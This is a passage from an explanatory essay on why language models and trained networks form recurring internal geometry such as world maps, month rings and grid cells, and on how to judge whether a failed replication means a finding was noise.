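The largest model Barenholtz probed has 7 billion parameters, and a bigger one might have a finer map. Recent evidence comes mostly from behaviour. In *GPSBench* (2026), models available in early 2026, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had to name the place at given coordinates. They got the country right 72% to 97% of the time but the city only 1% to 23%. There are far more cities than countries, so some of this gap would exist even with a good map. Small random changes to the coordinates made little difference to the results, so the models weren't just recalling memorised strings.

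Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models*, asked models from the GPT-OSS, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 families to describe locations within Los Angeles and London. Before fine-tuning, GPT-OSS and Qwen3.5 did worse than descriptions drawn at random from other locations, and Gemma 4 did only slightly better. After fine-tuning on coordinates written as text, the models learned the training locations well. For neighbourhoods missing from the training data, they did better when the team supplied each location as a continuous vector that already encodes distance. The models apparently don't build a smooth map of a city from written coordinates alone.

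Transformers can represent a city's layout precisely. *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) reports that the coordinates of Manhattan intersections could be predicted from a trained network's representations with an $R^2$ of 0.988. The same architecture with random weights scored about 0.5, so about half the variation in these coordinates was readable before any training.

### Whether models use the map

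The psychologist Gary Marcus objected to the original claim within weeks, writing in *muddles about models* that "Correlations aren't causal, semantic models." Gurnee and Tegmark had offered some causal evidence, based on single neurons in Llama-2 7B whose weights resemble the probe's directions. They set one time neuron to a range of values while the model completed sentences such as "was written in 19", and this changed the predicted decade for a song, a film and a book. Nine other neurons served as a comparison.

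Their evidence for space is less direct. They set two space neurons to zero and listed the passages where the model's predictions worsened most. These were mainly descriptions of tropical climates for one neuron and sentences ending in "Europe" for the other. The neurons clearly matter for text about places, but a neuron for "tropical" or "European" would produce the same lists even if the model had no map.

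In *More than Correlation*, Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023) altered GPT-Neo's activations as it completed sentences of the form "Paris is located in the country of". At layer 12, they nudged the city's activation 80 times to move a probe's prediction either closer to the city's true location or further from it. Moving the prediction closer raised the model's accuracy by 0.0018, while moving it further away reduced accuracy almost to zero.

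Chen and colleagues suggest that the imbalance arose because the model was already near its best. They may be right, but it could also be an artefact of the method. Movement towards the true location stops once the probe's output matches that location, while movement away has no natural limit, and 80 steps could carry an activation far outside the range that later layers can handle. In a different experiment, the team compared their nudges with random noise, which had no effect, but they reported no such control for this one. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) adds that the interventions tested only agreement with real geography, and that a model trained to predict text should not be judged by whether its answers are true.

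In a more specific test, the team moved Tokyo's activation towards the location of Buenos Aires. The scores for Argentina and Brazil rose and those for Japan and its neighbours fell, though not enough to change the answer. This is better evidence because the scores changed in the predicted direction, but they came from a separate classifier the team had trained on GPT-Neo's last layer, not from the model's own next-word predictions.

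### What a recurring map leaves open

Across model families, linear probes can recover locations at the scale of countries and continents. A team can expect to fit a rough location probe to almost any new language model, though the probe's accuracy will depend on the model's size and on how much text mentions the region. None of these studies of general language models compared training seeds or checked whether one model's errors about a country's position recur in another. Shared errors would be more informative than shared success, because every probe is fitted to the same true map.

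*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) proposes that a network uses a world model if it first maps the input to an internal state that corresponds to the state of the world, then maps that state to the output. This requires more than being able to read the state of the world from the network's representations. For geography, the model would have to work out a position from a name, then use the position to answer questions about distance, direction and neighbours.

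Moving Tokyo's activation to the position of Buenos Aires can't establish that a model uses position, because replacing a label for Japan with one for Argentina would change the country it names in the same way. A sharper test would move a city within one country. An analyst could move Lyon's activation to the position of Lille, changing only the directions that the probe reads, and ask the model whether the city is closer to Brussels or to Geneva. The country label stays the same, so only a model that uses position should change its answer. We would learn much more about world models by repeating this test in several model families than by producing another set of maps, because GloVe also has a map even though it doesn't answer questions.

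## Why unrelated models form the same shapes

GloVe contains a rough world map, although it learns only from a table of how often words appear near each other. Maps, rings and timelines may therefore recur across language models simply because the models learn from text in which these counts are similar. Karkada and colleagues developed this idea into a theory that derives the shapes from the counts.

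### From word counts to vectors

Let $P_i$ be the probability that a word picked at random from the text is word $i$, and $P_{ij}$ the probability that a randomly chosen pair of nearby words is $i$ and $j$. For two unrelated words, $P_{ij} = P_iP_j$. The theory uses the table

$$M_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij} - P_iP_j}{\tfrac12(P_{ij} + P_iP_j)}.$$

An entry is zero if two words appear together as often as expected by chance, and positive if they appear together more often. A pair that appears together twice as often as expected has an entry of 0.67.

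Earlier work by an overlapping team showed that word2vec in effect fits vectors so that their inner products match this table as closely as the number of dimensions allows. These vectors come from the table's eigenvectors. An eigenvector is a list $v$ of numbers, one per word, that is only rescaled when multiplied by the table, so $Mv = \lambda v$. The best $d$-dimensional vectors use the $d$ eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues $\lambda$, and word $i$ has the coordinate $\sqrt{\lambda}\,v_i$ along each. With enough dimensions, the inner products among the seven weekday vectors equal the seven-by-seven block of the table for weekdays, so we can ignore the other words.

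Now suppose that each entry in this block depends only on how many days apart the two days are. Monday and Tuesday then have the same entry as Thursday and Friday, or Sunday and Monday. Karkada and colleagues call this translation symmetry. Every block with this symmetry has sine and cosine waves as eigenvectors. To see why, multiply one row of the block by a cosine wave. The days $m$ places before and after day $d$ share the same entry, and

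$$\cos\theta(d+m) + \cos\theta(d-m) = 2\cos(\theta m)\cos(\theta d).$$

Each such pair gives the wave's value at day $d$ times a number that doesn't depend on $d$, so the whole row does too.

### A week worked by hand

Let the entries be 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 for days that are 0, 1, 2 and 3 apart. Neighbouring days then appear together 1.67 times as often as chance predicts, and days three apart 1.13 times as often. A wave with $k$ cycles per week has the eigenvalue

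$$\lambda_k = 1 + 2\left[0.5\cos\tfrac{2\pi k}{7} + 0.25\cos\tfrac{4\pi k}{7} + 0.125\cos\tfrac{6\pi k}{7}\right].$$

For $k = 1$ this is 1 + 0.623 − 0.111 − 0.225 = 1.287. Every wave except the constant one has a sine and a cosine version with the same eigenvalue.

| Cycles per week | Eigenvalue | Share of variance after centring | Order of the days around the circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.75, once | None | All at one point |
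| 1 | 1.287, twice | 61% | Mon, Tue, Wed, Thu, Fri, Sat, Sun |
| 2 | 0.483, twice | 23% | Mon, Fri, Tue, Sat, Wed, Sun, Thu |
| 3 | 0.355, twice | 17% | Mon, Sat, Thu, Tue, Sun, Fri, Wed |

The constant wave gives every day the same coordinate, so subtracting the mean removes it. The other eigenvalues add up to 4.25, and the first pair holds 2.574 of that, or 61%. In its plane, day $d$ sits at

$$0.61\left(\cos\tfrac{2\pi d}{7},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi d}{7}\right),$$

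so the seven days are evenly spaced around a circle in calendar order. The only inputs were that nearby days appear together more often and that Sunday is next to Monday.

The other two planes also contain perfect circles, but with the days in the wrong order, so an analyst who looks at the wrong plane could report a failed replication. Because the sine and cosine have equal eigenvalues, PCA can return any two perpendicular directions within the plane. Monday can therefore appear at a different angle in each model, and the days can run clockwise or counterclockwise.

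The 61% is less certain than the order. If each day's entry with itself were 2 instead of 1, every eigenvalue would rise by 1. The planes would stay the same, but the first pair's share would drop to 45%. Karkada and colleagues found that a smooth curve described the counts for months in real text well, except where a month is paired with itself.

### Timelines and maps

Years don't wrap around, so the waves no longer have to complete a whole number of cycles. Karkada and colleagues solved the case where co-occurrence falls exponentially with the gap between two years. The first component rises through the middle of the period and the second is a single hump, so plotting one against the other gives an open horseshoe. Later components oscillate faster and with smaller amplitudes, adding ripples to the curve.

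PCA also produces waves from a random walk, so waves alone are poor evidence of a timeline. The text determines which items are close to each other and whether the sequence forms a loop.

The theory also explains why a linear probe can read the year. A probe can add waves to approximate a straight line, and more components make the approximation better. Karkada and colleagues proved that with $r$ components, the squared error falls at least as fast as about $r^{-1/D}$, where $D$ is 1 for a timeline and 2 for a map. Halving this bound takes twice as many components for a timeline and four times as many for a map. Their proof assumes a sequence that wraps around, but the error for the years 1900 to 2020 also fell at the predicted rate. When they trained the probe on 60 years, its error on the other years peaked at 60 components, just enough to fit the training years perfectly.

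### Tests on real text

Karkada and colleagues counted words in 2.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia and computed the eigenvectors without training word2vec. The months formed a loop and the years an open, rippled curve. For US states, the leading components varied slowly across the map. The researchers found similar shapes in the language model Gemma 2 2B. They tested EmbeddingGemma, which turns a text into a single vector, only on states.

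These tests are narrower than the theory. Both neural models belong to the Gemma line, most comparisons with them are visual, and none of the tests used weekdays. Support for applying the theory to other model families therefore depends on the rings other researchers have found.

Distortions in the shapes may be the best evidence of why unrelated models form them. In the word vectors, "May" sits off the loop of months because it is also a verb. The curve for years has kinks at the two World Wars, which many Wikipedia articles discuss. In Gemma, the bare word "May" stays out of place at every layer, but with the prompt "The month of the year is May" it moves towards the loop from layer to layer. A theory of fixed word vectors can explain why "May" starts out of place, but not why it moves towards the loop in context.

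Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, repeated the month analysis on a 17-million-token sample of Wikipedia. The number of months between two names explained 87% of the variation in their table entries. The predicted positions in the first two planes matched the observed ones with an average cosine of 0.96, compared with 0.35 when they shuffled the month labels. In the leading plane, neighbouring months were typically 31° apart, close to the 30° expected for a perfect circle.

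It is less clear why transformers end up with the same geometry, since they do much more than match pairs of words. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) offers a partial explanation. The average attention between two words across a corpus correlates strongly with how often they appear together, so attention may carry the same statistics into later layers.

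### Removing the months' own counts

Karkada and colleagues then removed the evidence that the theory seems to need by setting all 144 entries that pair a month with a month to zero, as if the months were unrelated. They describe this as removing every sentence that mentions two months, although deleting whole sentences would also have changed the counts for other words. They used 1,000-dimensional vectors for a vocabulary of 25,000 words and left "May" out of the PCA. The months still formed a circle in the right order, and the inner products of their vectors closely matched the original values of the deleted entries.

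The circle persists because the use of many other words also depends on the season. "Ski" appears more often with December than with August, and "beach" appears more often with August. So two winter months can end up close together by appearing with the same words, even if they never appear in the same sentence as each other.

In the model that Karkada and colleagues built to explain this, each word $i$ has a favourite time of year $t_i$, and its frequency at time $t$ is

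$$P(i \mid t) = P_i\,[1 + g(t - t_i)],$$

where $g$ peaks at zero. Averaging over the year gives

$$P_{ij} = P_iP_j\,[1 + K(t_i - t_j)],$$

where $K$ measures how much the two words' seasons overlap. The translation symmetry now follows from the hidden variable, the time of year, and applies to every seasonal word.

The eigenvalues of the yearly waves grow in proportion to the number of words, which is why that number matters. No entry in the table can exceed 2 in size, so setting a 12-by-12 block to zero can't change any eigenvalue by more than 24. With enough seasonal words, this change is too small to disturb the leading waves. But if the vectors had as many dimensions as there are words, their inner products would reproduce the zeros too, and according to this theory the circle would disappear.

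To check the explanation, the team shrank the table to the twelve months and ten seasonal words, again with no month-to-month information, and the circle reappeared. When they replaced the seasonal words with the words "one" to "seventeen", the months came out in the wrong order. The team had picked the seasonal words by how well they lined up with the months' own vectors, which makes success more likely. Randomly chosen words also reduced the error, but more slowly.

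Models can therefore form the same ring even when their training corpora differ a good deal in how often they list months together. Filtering out such lists probably won't remove the ring from a model.

### How much room the network has

*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* reaches a similar conclusion from a different task. It represents each passage of Wikipedia as a list of 10,000 zeros and ones that records which common words appear. An autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, has to squeeze this list into $m$ numbers. Each word $i$ has a direction $w_i$, and the network reconstructs its value $f_i$ as

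$$\hat f_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\|w_i\|^2 f_i + \sum_{j\neq i}(w_i\cdot w_j)\,f_j + b_i\Big),$$

where ReLU replaces negative results with zero and $b_i$ is a learned offset.

The sum is interference from the other words in the passage. This interference can help when words are correlated, although many researchers had treated it as noise for the network to minimise. If "December" is in a passage, "Christmas" often is too, so a little interference from one to the other improves the reconstruction. When a passage contains all twelve months, their effects on "Christmas" nearly cancel. Placing the months in a circle lets the network reconstruct them with fewer dimensions and smaller weights.

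Whether a circle forms depends on how tightly the network compresses the features. In artificial data with twelve cyclically correlated features, the features formed a circle when the network had fewer than six dimensions. With six to ten dimensions they formed opposite pairs, and with twelve each had its own perpendicular direction, so there was no circle. On real text, the months formed a circle at 1,000 dimensions. As the number of dimensions increased, this circle disappeared before the order of the Roman numerals did. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, restored clusters of related words in networks wide enough to have lost them.

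The two theories therefore make different predictions about very wide models. Word embeddings have to reproduce the counts, so with the original table the circle remains however many dimensions they have. An autoencoder only has to reconstruct the words, so with enough dimensions it can represent each one separately. Language models probably fall in between, since they have to distinguish January from February and also predict the surrounding words. If a very wide model lacked the circle, that wouldn't show that the text lacks the pattern.

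### What should recur, and what should change

Two models trained on the same text from different seeds share the same table of counts. The theory therefore predicts that their vectors have the same inner products, and so the same distances, but may differ by a rotation. This fits the finding that a single rotation accounts for much of the difference between Pythia seeds. Model families trained on similar text should agree nearly as well as two seeds do.

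The leading ring should also recur more reliably than finer structure. In the worked example, its eigenvalue is 1.287, far above the other two, 0.483 and 0.355. Those two are close together, so a modest change in the text could swap or mix their planes.

Different text should produce a different shape. A corpus of timetables for classes held every other day might swap the entries 0.5 and 0.25 in the worked example. The wave with three cycles per week would then have the largest eigenvalue, 1.117. The leading plane would still show a perfect circle, but the days would run around it in the order Monday, Wednesday, Friday, Sunday, Tuesday, Thursday, Saturday.

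Chords in music are a real example of this. Storan and colleagues counted chords in 371 Bach chorales and found that the leading plane orders the chords by fifths (C, G, D and so on) rather than by pitch. The predicted positions matched the measured ones with an average cosine of 0.98. The same pattern appeared in the activations of ChordBERT, a small transformer trained on chord sequences.

Storan and colleagues' work on stars is the closest thing to a direct test of different texts. Other researchers had found that language models represent 188 stars and constellations on a sphere that matches the night sky, and the team looked for the source of this pattern in text. In the Wikipedia sample, how often two objects appeared together was almost unrelated to their separation in the sky (a correlation of 0.01), because the text mostly uses the names in other senses. In four stargazing guides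 totaling only 131,000 tokens, the correlations ranged from 0.22 to 0.45. Word vectors built from the guides placed the objects roughly on the true sphere, with an average cosine of 0.55, compared with 0.22 for shuffled objects and 0.92 for Mistral Large 2.

The contrast between the texts is large, but the team chose the four guides from 24 astronomy books because their counts tracked the sky. At their 5% threshold, about one book would have passed by chance. The vectors from the guides show that suitable text can produce the sphere, but not that astronomy books usually do. Simulations suggested that 32 to 64 times as much text of this kind would match Mistral's accuracy. The finer waves that the theory predicts appeared in order in five of the seven language models the team examined, and the theory doesn't explain why the other two differ.

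### Other languages and calendars

A similar test can be run across languages. *Local similarity and global variability characterize the semantic space of human languages* (Lewis, Cahill and colleagues, 2023) compared models trained on Wikipedia in 35 languages. Meanings varied less across languages within a domain than between domains. This is encouraging for a ring, which concerns one small domain, but the study did not test for rings.

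*Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) found that colour words have a stable arrangement across languages, most clearly in early layers, but that this arrangement doesn't closely match human colour perception. This fits the idea that the arrangement comes from text better than the Platonic idea that it comes from a shared reality. But a multilingual model learns all its languages together, so agreement between its languages is weaker evidence than agreement between separately trained models. The same problem affects *Time Travel Engine* (2026), which found directions for historical periods using English and then used them to steer a model's answers to Chinese prompts.

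*What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Bhatia, Isa and colleagues, 2026) tested models in five languages with Gregorian, Islamic and Chinese lunar dates. It probed for years, months and days along straight lines, so it could easily have missed a ring. Even on a perfect ring of twelve months, a linear probe for the month's number has an $R^2$ of only 0.63, because the number drops from 12 to 1 between two neighbouring months.

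No published study appears to have compared month rings across corpora where the theory predicts different results. Australian text would be a good first test. The Wikipedia autoencoder in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* placed "summer" in line with the months it appears with. In a model trained only on Australian text, the months should keep their order, but "summer" should move to the other side of the ring, near January.

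The Islamic calendar allows a harder test. Its months drift through the seasons over about 33 years, so seasonal words such as "ski" can't establish their order. Deleting the month-to-month counts should therefore damage the ring of Islamic months more than the Gregorian one, although words for fasting and pilgrimage may preserve some of the order. Researchers could try both tests on word counts first, record the predicted shape, and then train several seeds of a small model on each corpus.

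### Other origins, and the question of use

A map can also form because a task requires coordinates, and it may look just like one that comes from word co-occurrence. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* includes a small network that learned the relative directions of pairs of US cities, for example that Seattle is north-west of Denver. No pair appeared more than once, so there were no correlations between cities to learn from. The network still formed a map, and a linear probe predicted the coordinates of held-out cities with an $R^2$ of 0.98. Removing the directions that encoded the map reduced the network's accuracy from 98% to 22%.

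*Structure Before Collapse* (2026) reports that semantic structure can appear early in training even when contexts share no next-token statistics, and then fade. Pairwise counts also don't fully explain number vectors, since Fu and colleagues found that the periodic spikes in these vectors can come from token frequencies alone.

The theory also doesn't predict whether later layers use a shape. Llama 3.1 8B has the month ring that the counts predict, yet it adds months as ordinary numbers. To test this further, Feucht and colleagues fitted probes to plain sums and found circles with periods such as 2, 5 and 10. They then moved activations along those circles while the model answered questions about months, and its answers shifted towards the month that matched the new total. This only worked when they made the circles ten times their normal size, which suggests that other features also contribute.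 But these number circles did change the answers, and the co-occurrence of month names doesn't predict them.

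## What a failure to recur shows: the case of grid cells

A shape can fail to appear in a new network even when the original analyst did not fit noise. A dispute over grid cells that began in neuroscience in 2022 is a good example, because thousands of networks failed to develop a pattern that others develop fairly reliably.

The pattern comes from grid cells, neurons in the entorhinal cortex. Each one fires at many places in a room, and those places form a lattice of equilateral triangles across the floor. Researchers call the lattice hexagonal because every point has six nearest neighbours. Grid cells are grouped into modules. The lattices of cells in the same module have the same spacing and orientation but are shifted relative to one another, and an animal has a handful of modules with different spacings. Place cells, in the nearby hippocampus, fire at one or several locations that form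 no lattice.

Grid cells probably help with path integration, or tracking your position by adding up your movements. Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2023), extending work from 2019, reported that recurrent networks develop hexagonal grid cells when they learn this task with nonnegative firing (no unit's activity can fall below zero). If learning the task were enough to produce hexagonal grid cells, that would help explain why mammals have them.

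### Eleven thousand networks

In *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022) trained more than 11,000 networks to path integrate. Each network received a starting position in a simulated square arena 2.2 metres wide, then a series of velocities, and had to output the resulting position. The team varied the architecture, activation function, optimiser, seed and output code (the format in which the network gives the position). A network passed if its error was below 10 cm.

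The test for grid cells was lenient, since a single unit with a high grid score was enough to pass. This score measures how well a unit's activity map matches itself after a 60° rotation. A unit can score highly with triangular symmetry alone, without the repeating pattern of a grid cell.

Nearly 90% of the networks learned the task, but only about 10% of those had even one grid-like unit, according to the McGovern Institute's *Study urges caution when comparing neural networks to the brain* (2022). These percentages depend on which settings the researchers include. For an earlier set of more than 3,500 networks, Schaeffer had reported that 60% learned the task and 7% showed possible grid cells. If a pattern appears in every network that meets some condition and in no others, the reported percentage will equal the share of tested networks that meet the condition, whether that is 10% or 50%.

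The results for each output code are more informative.

| Output code | What the network has to report | Grid-like units? |
|---|---|---|
| Cartesian | Two coordinates | No |
| Polar | A distance and an angle | No |
| Gaussian | The activity of many simulated place cells, each with one bump around its own location | No |
| Difference of Gaussians, equal heights | The same, minus a wider bump of equal height | No |
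| Difference of softmaxes | The same, but with each kind of bump scaled to a fixed total across the cells | Yes, at suitable widths |
| Difference of softmaxes, varied | The same, but with several bumps of different sizes per cell, as in real place cells | No |

The earlier papers described the equal-height version, but their code used softmaxes. Anyone who rebuilt the network from the published description would have found no grids.

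### Why the output code matters

As with the weekday ring, waves are the best patterns for a network to learn because the correlations depend only on displacement, and the network learns the wavelength that is strongest in the targets. Requiring firing rates to be nonnegative then favours three waves at 60° to one another, whose sum peaks on a hexagonal lattice.

A plain Gaussian bump is strongest at frequency zero, which is a flat pattern. Subtracting a wider bump can change that. For a bump of width $\sigma$ and height $\alpha_E$, minus one of width $2\sigma$ and height $\alpha_I$, the strength at frequency $k$ in two dimensions is proportional to

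$$\alpha_E\, e^{-\sigma^2k^2/2} - 4\alpha_I\, e^{-2\sigma^2k^2}.$$

The square of this number determines which pattern dominates. If both bumps have height 1, the strength is −3 at frequency zero and never rises above 0.30 at any other frequency, so the flat pattern easily dominates. But the softmax divides each bump by its total over all the place cells. The wider bump's total is four times as large, so its height becomes a quarter of the other's. The two terms then cancel at frequency zero, and the strongest wave has a wavelength of about 6.5$\sigma$, or 78 cm for the usual width of 12 cm.

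The researcher's choice of width therefore sets the spacing of the lattice. Schaeffer and colleagues confirmed this in trained networks. They also found that nearly every network had only one typical spacing, whereas animals have several.

### One run in 1,086

The theory also predicts which ratios of the two heights produce grids. Schaeffer's team trained networks across many ratios. As expected, networks with ratios outside the predicted range had no lattices, but most networks with ratios inside it scored no better than random noise that the team had smoothed and cut off at zero.

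The team then searched the promising range more closely. One of 1,086 runs, with a height ratio of about 3.57, beat the softmax networks. The two other runs with the same settings but different seeds "produced poor gridness".

This is weaker evidence of a fluke than it sounds. Excluding the run that the team singled out because it succeeded, only two runs used this setting, and both failed. If the setting produced grids half the time, two runs would both fail a quarter of the time. But the best of 1,086 runs can easily look impressive by luck. Ten more seeds at this setting would have helped to settle the question.

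### The reply and what followed

Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2022) replied in *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators* that grids emerge robustly where their theory predicts them and not elsewhere. The 10% figure is weak evidence against this claim, because the 11,000 networks included many settings for which the theory predicts no grids. The critics' results for different height ratios are a better test, and in those results most networks inside the predicted range also had no lattices.

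In *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators* (2023), the critics Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues replied that researchers had chosen a target with the lattice's frequency built in, then presented the grids as a natural result of path integration. They said that this was their complaint, not fine-tuning. Their best evidence came from Sorscher's own 2019 paper, in which autoencoders trained on the same targets also developed grid-like units, even though they received no velocities to integrate.

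They also complained that the later paper's highlights, summary and introduction left out the special targets. This is fair criticism of the highlights, which mention only nonnegative firing. But a short description published with the paper does call centre-surround outputs (targets with a peak surrounded by a dip) essential.

Two narrower disagreements show how hard it can be to compare results. The first is about the width of the target bump. In a summary of the 2022 paper, Schaeffer wrote that 12 cm worked well, while 11 and 13 cm produced grids much less often. Sorscher's team reported that the result was robust from 11 to 13 cm, using networks with 4,096 units instead of 1,024. When Schaeffer and colleagues reran their wider range of widths with 4,096 units, the grids were again highly sensitive to the width. The two teams' accounts of 11 and 13 cm conflict, although grids could be robust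 from 11 to 13 cm and still disappear at more distant widths.

The second concerns plain Gaussian targets. Sorscher's team released code in which these targets produced square lattices, but the network had a different design, with a layer that used dropout, meaning that training randomly switched off half the units at each step. When Schaeffer's team reduced or removed the dropout, the lattices disappeared and the network tracked its position just as well.

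The critics also asked whether real place cells meet the theory's conditions. In *Testing Assumptions Underlying a Unified Theory for the Origin of Grid Cells*, Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023) analysed 320 recording sessions and found that the correlation between two places did not depend only on the displacement between them. Voltage recordings from individual place cells also showed no dip around the peak. One of their p-values was about $10^{-87}$, but this overstates the case because they compared the recordings with perfectly uniform artificial cells, which no real population would match exactly. The test can't show how much unevenness a network can tolerate before its grids disappear.

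In their review *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?*, Dorrell and Whittington (2026) call the need for particular parameters "clearly not fatal", since the brain could use those parameters. They consider the target's shape a bigger threat, because nobody has observed it in place cells.

Dorrell and Whittington also credit path integration with aligning the lattices. Methods that only fit the targets produce lattices in two orientations, 30° apart, which animals don't have. When a network must also path integrate, its lattices line up. They conclude that networks robustly learn grid cells if they combine path integration, a code for position and biological constraints such as low, nonnegative firing, although the exact constraints remain unclear. Even then, the networks may not use the grid cells to path integrate. In some of the studies they review, units with striped patterns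 tracked position, and the network could path integrate without its grid cells.

One peer reviewer objected that researchers who adjust parameters until grids appear can't draw strong conclusions about what grid cells are for. Dorrell and Whittington replied that a theory that works only for certain parameters is correct within that range, and they recommended parameter sweeps to find its limits. The reviewer's point still seems right where nobody has measured the parameters in the brain. In this case, the available measurements of place cells are mostly evidence against the parameters that produce grids.

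The claim that path integration is enough to produce grids has failed. The narrower claim, that grids appear when firing is nonnegative and the target is suitable, has held up fairly well, though the two sides disagree about how narrow the range of suitable targets is. An analyst who picked one of the 11,000 networks at random would probably have found no grids and might have wrongly dismissed the original result as noise.

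### Five readings of a failure

A shape sometimes fails to recur in a new run because the original finding was noise. Sorscher's team had argued that the hexagonal units in an influential 2018 network were indistinguishable from smoothed noise. But there are at least four other explanations to consider.

| Reading | Example | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The original shape was noise | The hexagonal units in the 2018 network | Retrain the original recipe and compare its scores with those of noise |
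| The shape needs a condition that the new run lacks | Grids need a suitable target; the LSTM lacked readable remainders until it had residual connections | Restore the original conditions one at a time |
| The spaces are misaligned | A sparse autoencoder failed on another seed until the analyst rotated the activations | Align the models on other data, or search for the shape afresh |
| The test is too weak | Two sibling seeds can't rule out a shape that appears in half of all runs | Add seeds, and test whether the method can find a shape planted on purpose |
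| The method changed | A network built with equal-height bumps instead of softmaxes | Run the new code on the original model |

An analyst can estimate how often a test would miss a real shape by planting one in the data. For the weekday ring, the analyst could shuffle the day labels in the new model's activations, add a ring of the same relative size as the original, and run the test. Suppose the test finds the planted ring in only 60% of many such shuffles. It would then miss a real ring of that size in 40% of runs, even if every model had one.

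### How far one failure should move us

Bayes' rule turns these failure rates into a probability that the shape is real. Suppose we start with even odds that a finding is real or noise, and that a noise finding fails in a new run 95% of the time, because the test has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If a real shape fails in a fraction $f$ of runs, then after one failure

$$P(\text{real} \mid \text{failure}) = \frac{0.5f}{0.5f + 0.5 \times 0.95} = \frac{f}{f + 0.95}.$$

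With $f = 0.1$, the probability is about 10%. But if the shape appears in only half of runs, $f$ is 0.5 and the probability is still about 34%. For several independent failures, we raise both failure rates to the power of the number of runs.

| Failures in a row | Real shape appears in 90% of runs | Real shape appears in 50% of runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 34% |
| 2 | 1% | 22% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 13% |
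| 5 | 0.001% | 4% |

A single failure to recur is strong evidence against a shape that should appear in nearly every run, but much weaker evidence against one that appears only with some seeds. The analyst should therefore estimate how often a real shape would appear before seeing any failures, for instance by checking other seeds of the original training recipe.

How likely a shape is to be real after a failure also depends on how likely it was before. Suppose a shape would appear in 90% of runs if it were real, and its probability of being real starts at 50%. Passing the test in one new run raises that probability to about 95%, and failing in the next run lowers it only to about 65%. But a finding that came from searching 1,086 runs should start well below 50%.

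Repeated failures also count for less if they could share a cause. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the replication contains a mistake, such as the wrong output code, that makes every run fail. If a real shape would otherwise appear in 90% of runs, one failure leaves a 23% probability that the shape is real, and five failures still leave about 20%, compared with 0.001% in the table. Checking for the mistake would be far more useful than a sixth run. For the same reason, thousands of grid-free networks with Gaussian targets provide a lot of evidence about Gaussian targets and very little about softmax ones.

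### Before calling a finding noise

The cheapest checks come first, since most of them need no new training.

1. **Run the new code on the original model.** If the shape doesn't appear there either, the new analysis differs from the old one, or the original result contained an error. The new model isn't to blame.
2. **Compare the original code with the published description.** Look especially at scaling, layer, token and prompts.
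3. **Check that the new model trained properly.** Use a rule that ignores the shape, such as a limit on the training loss. For a claim about use, also check that the model can do the task.
4. **Plant the shape.** If the test often misses it, improve the test before drawing any conclusion.
5. **Look elsewhere in the new model.** Realign the spaces on other data, then try other layers and planes. Count these extra looks when setting the chance level, and confirm anything they turn up in another run.
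6. **Restore the original conditions one at a time.** Train several seeds for each change. If one change brings the shape back, the original claim was too broad.
7. **Retrain the original recipe with new seeds.** If the shape passes no more often than chance in a reasonable number of runs, noise is the best explanation.

Whatever the outcome, the analyst should publish the exact claim and passing threshold, the score of every run, the chance level, and how often the test found a planted shape. The analyst should also release the code and trained weights so that others can repeat the first check. Results should be reported separately for each condition, because a single percentage for a mixed set of networks mostly reflects how many came from each condition. The headline should state which claim failed. "Path integration alone rarely produces grid cells" is accurate, but "grid cells don't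 replicate" would be wrong for networks with the right targets.
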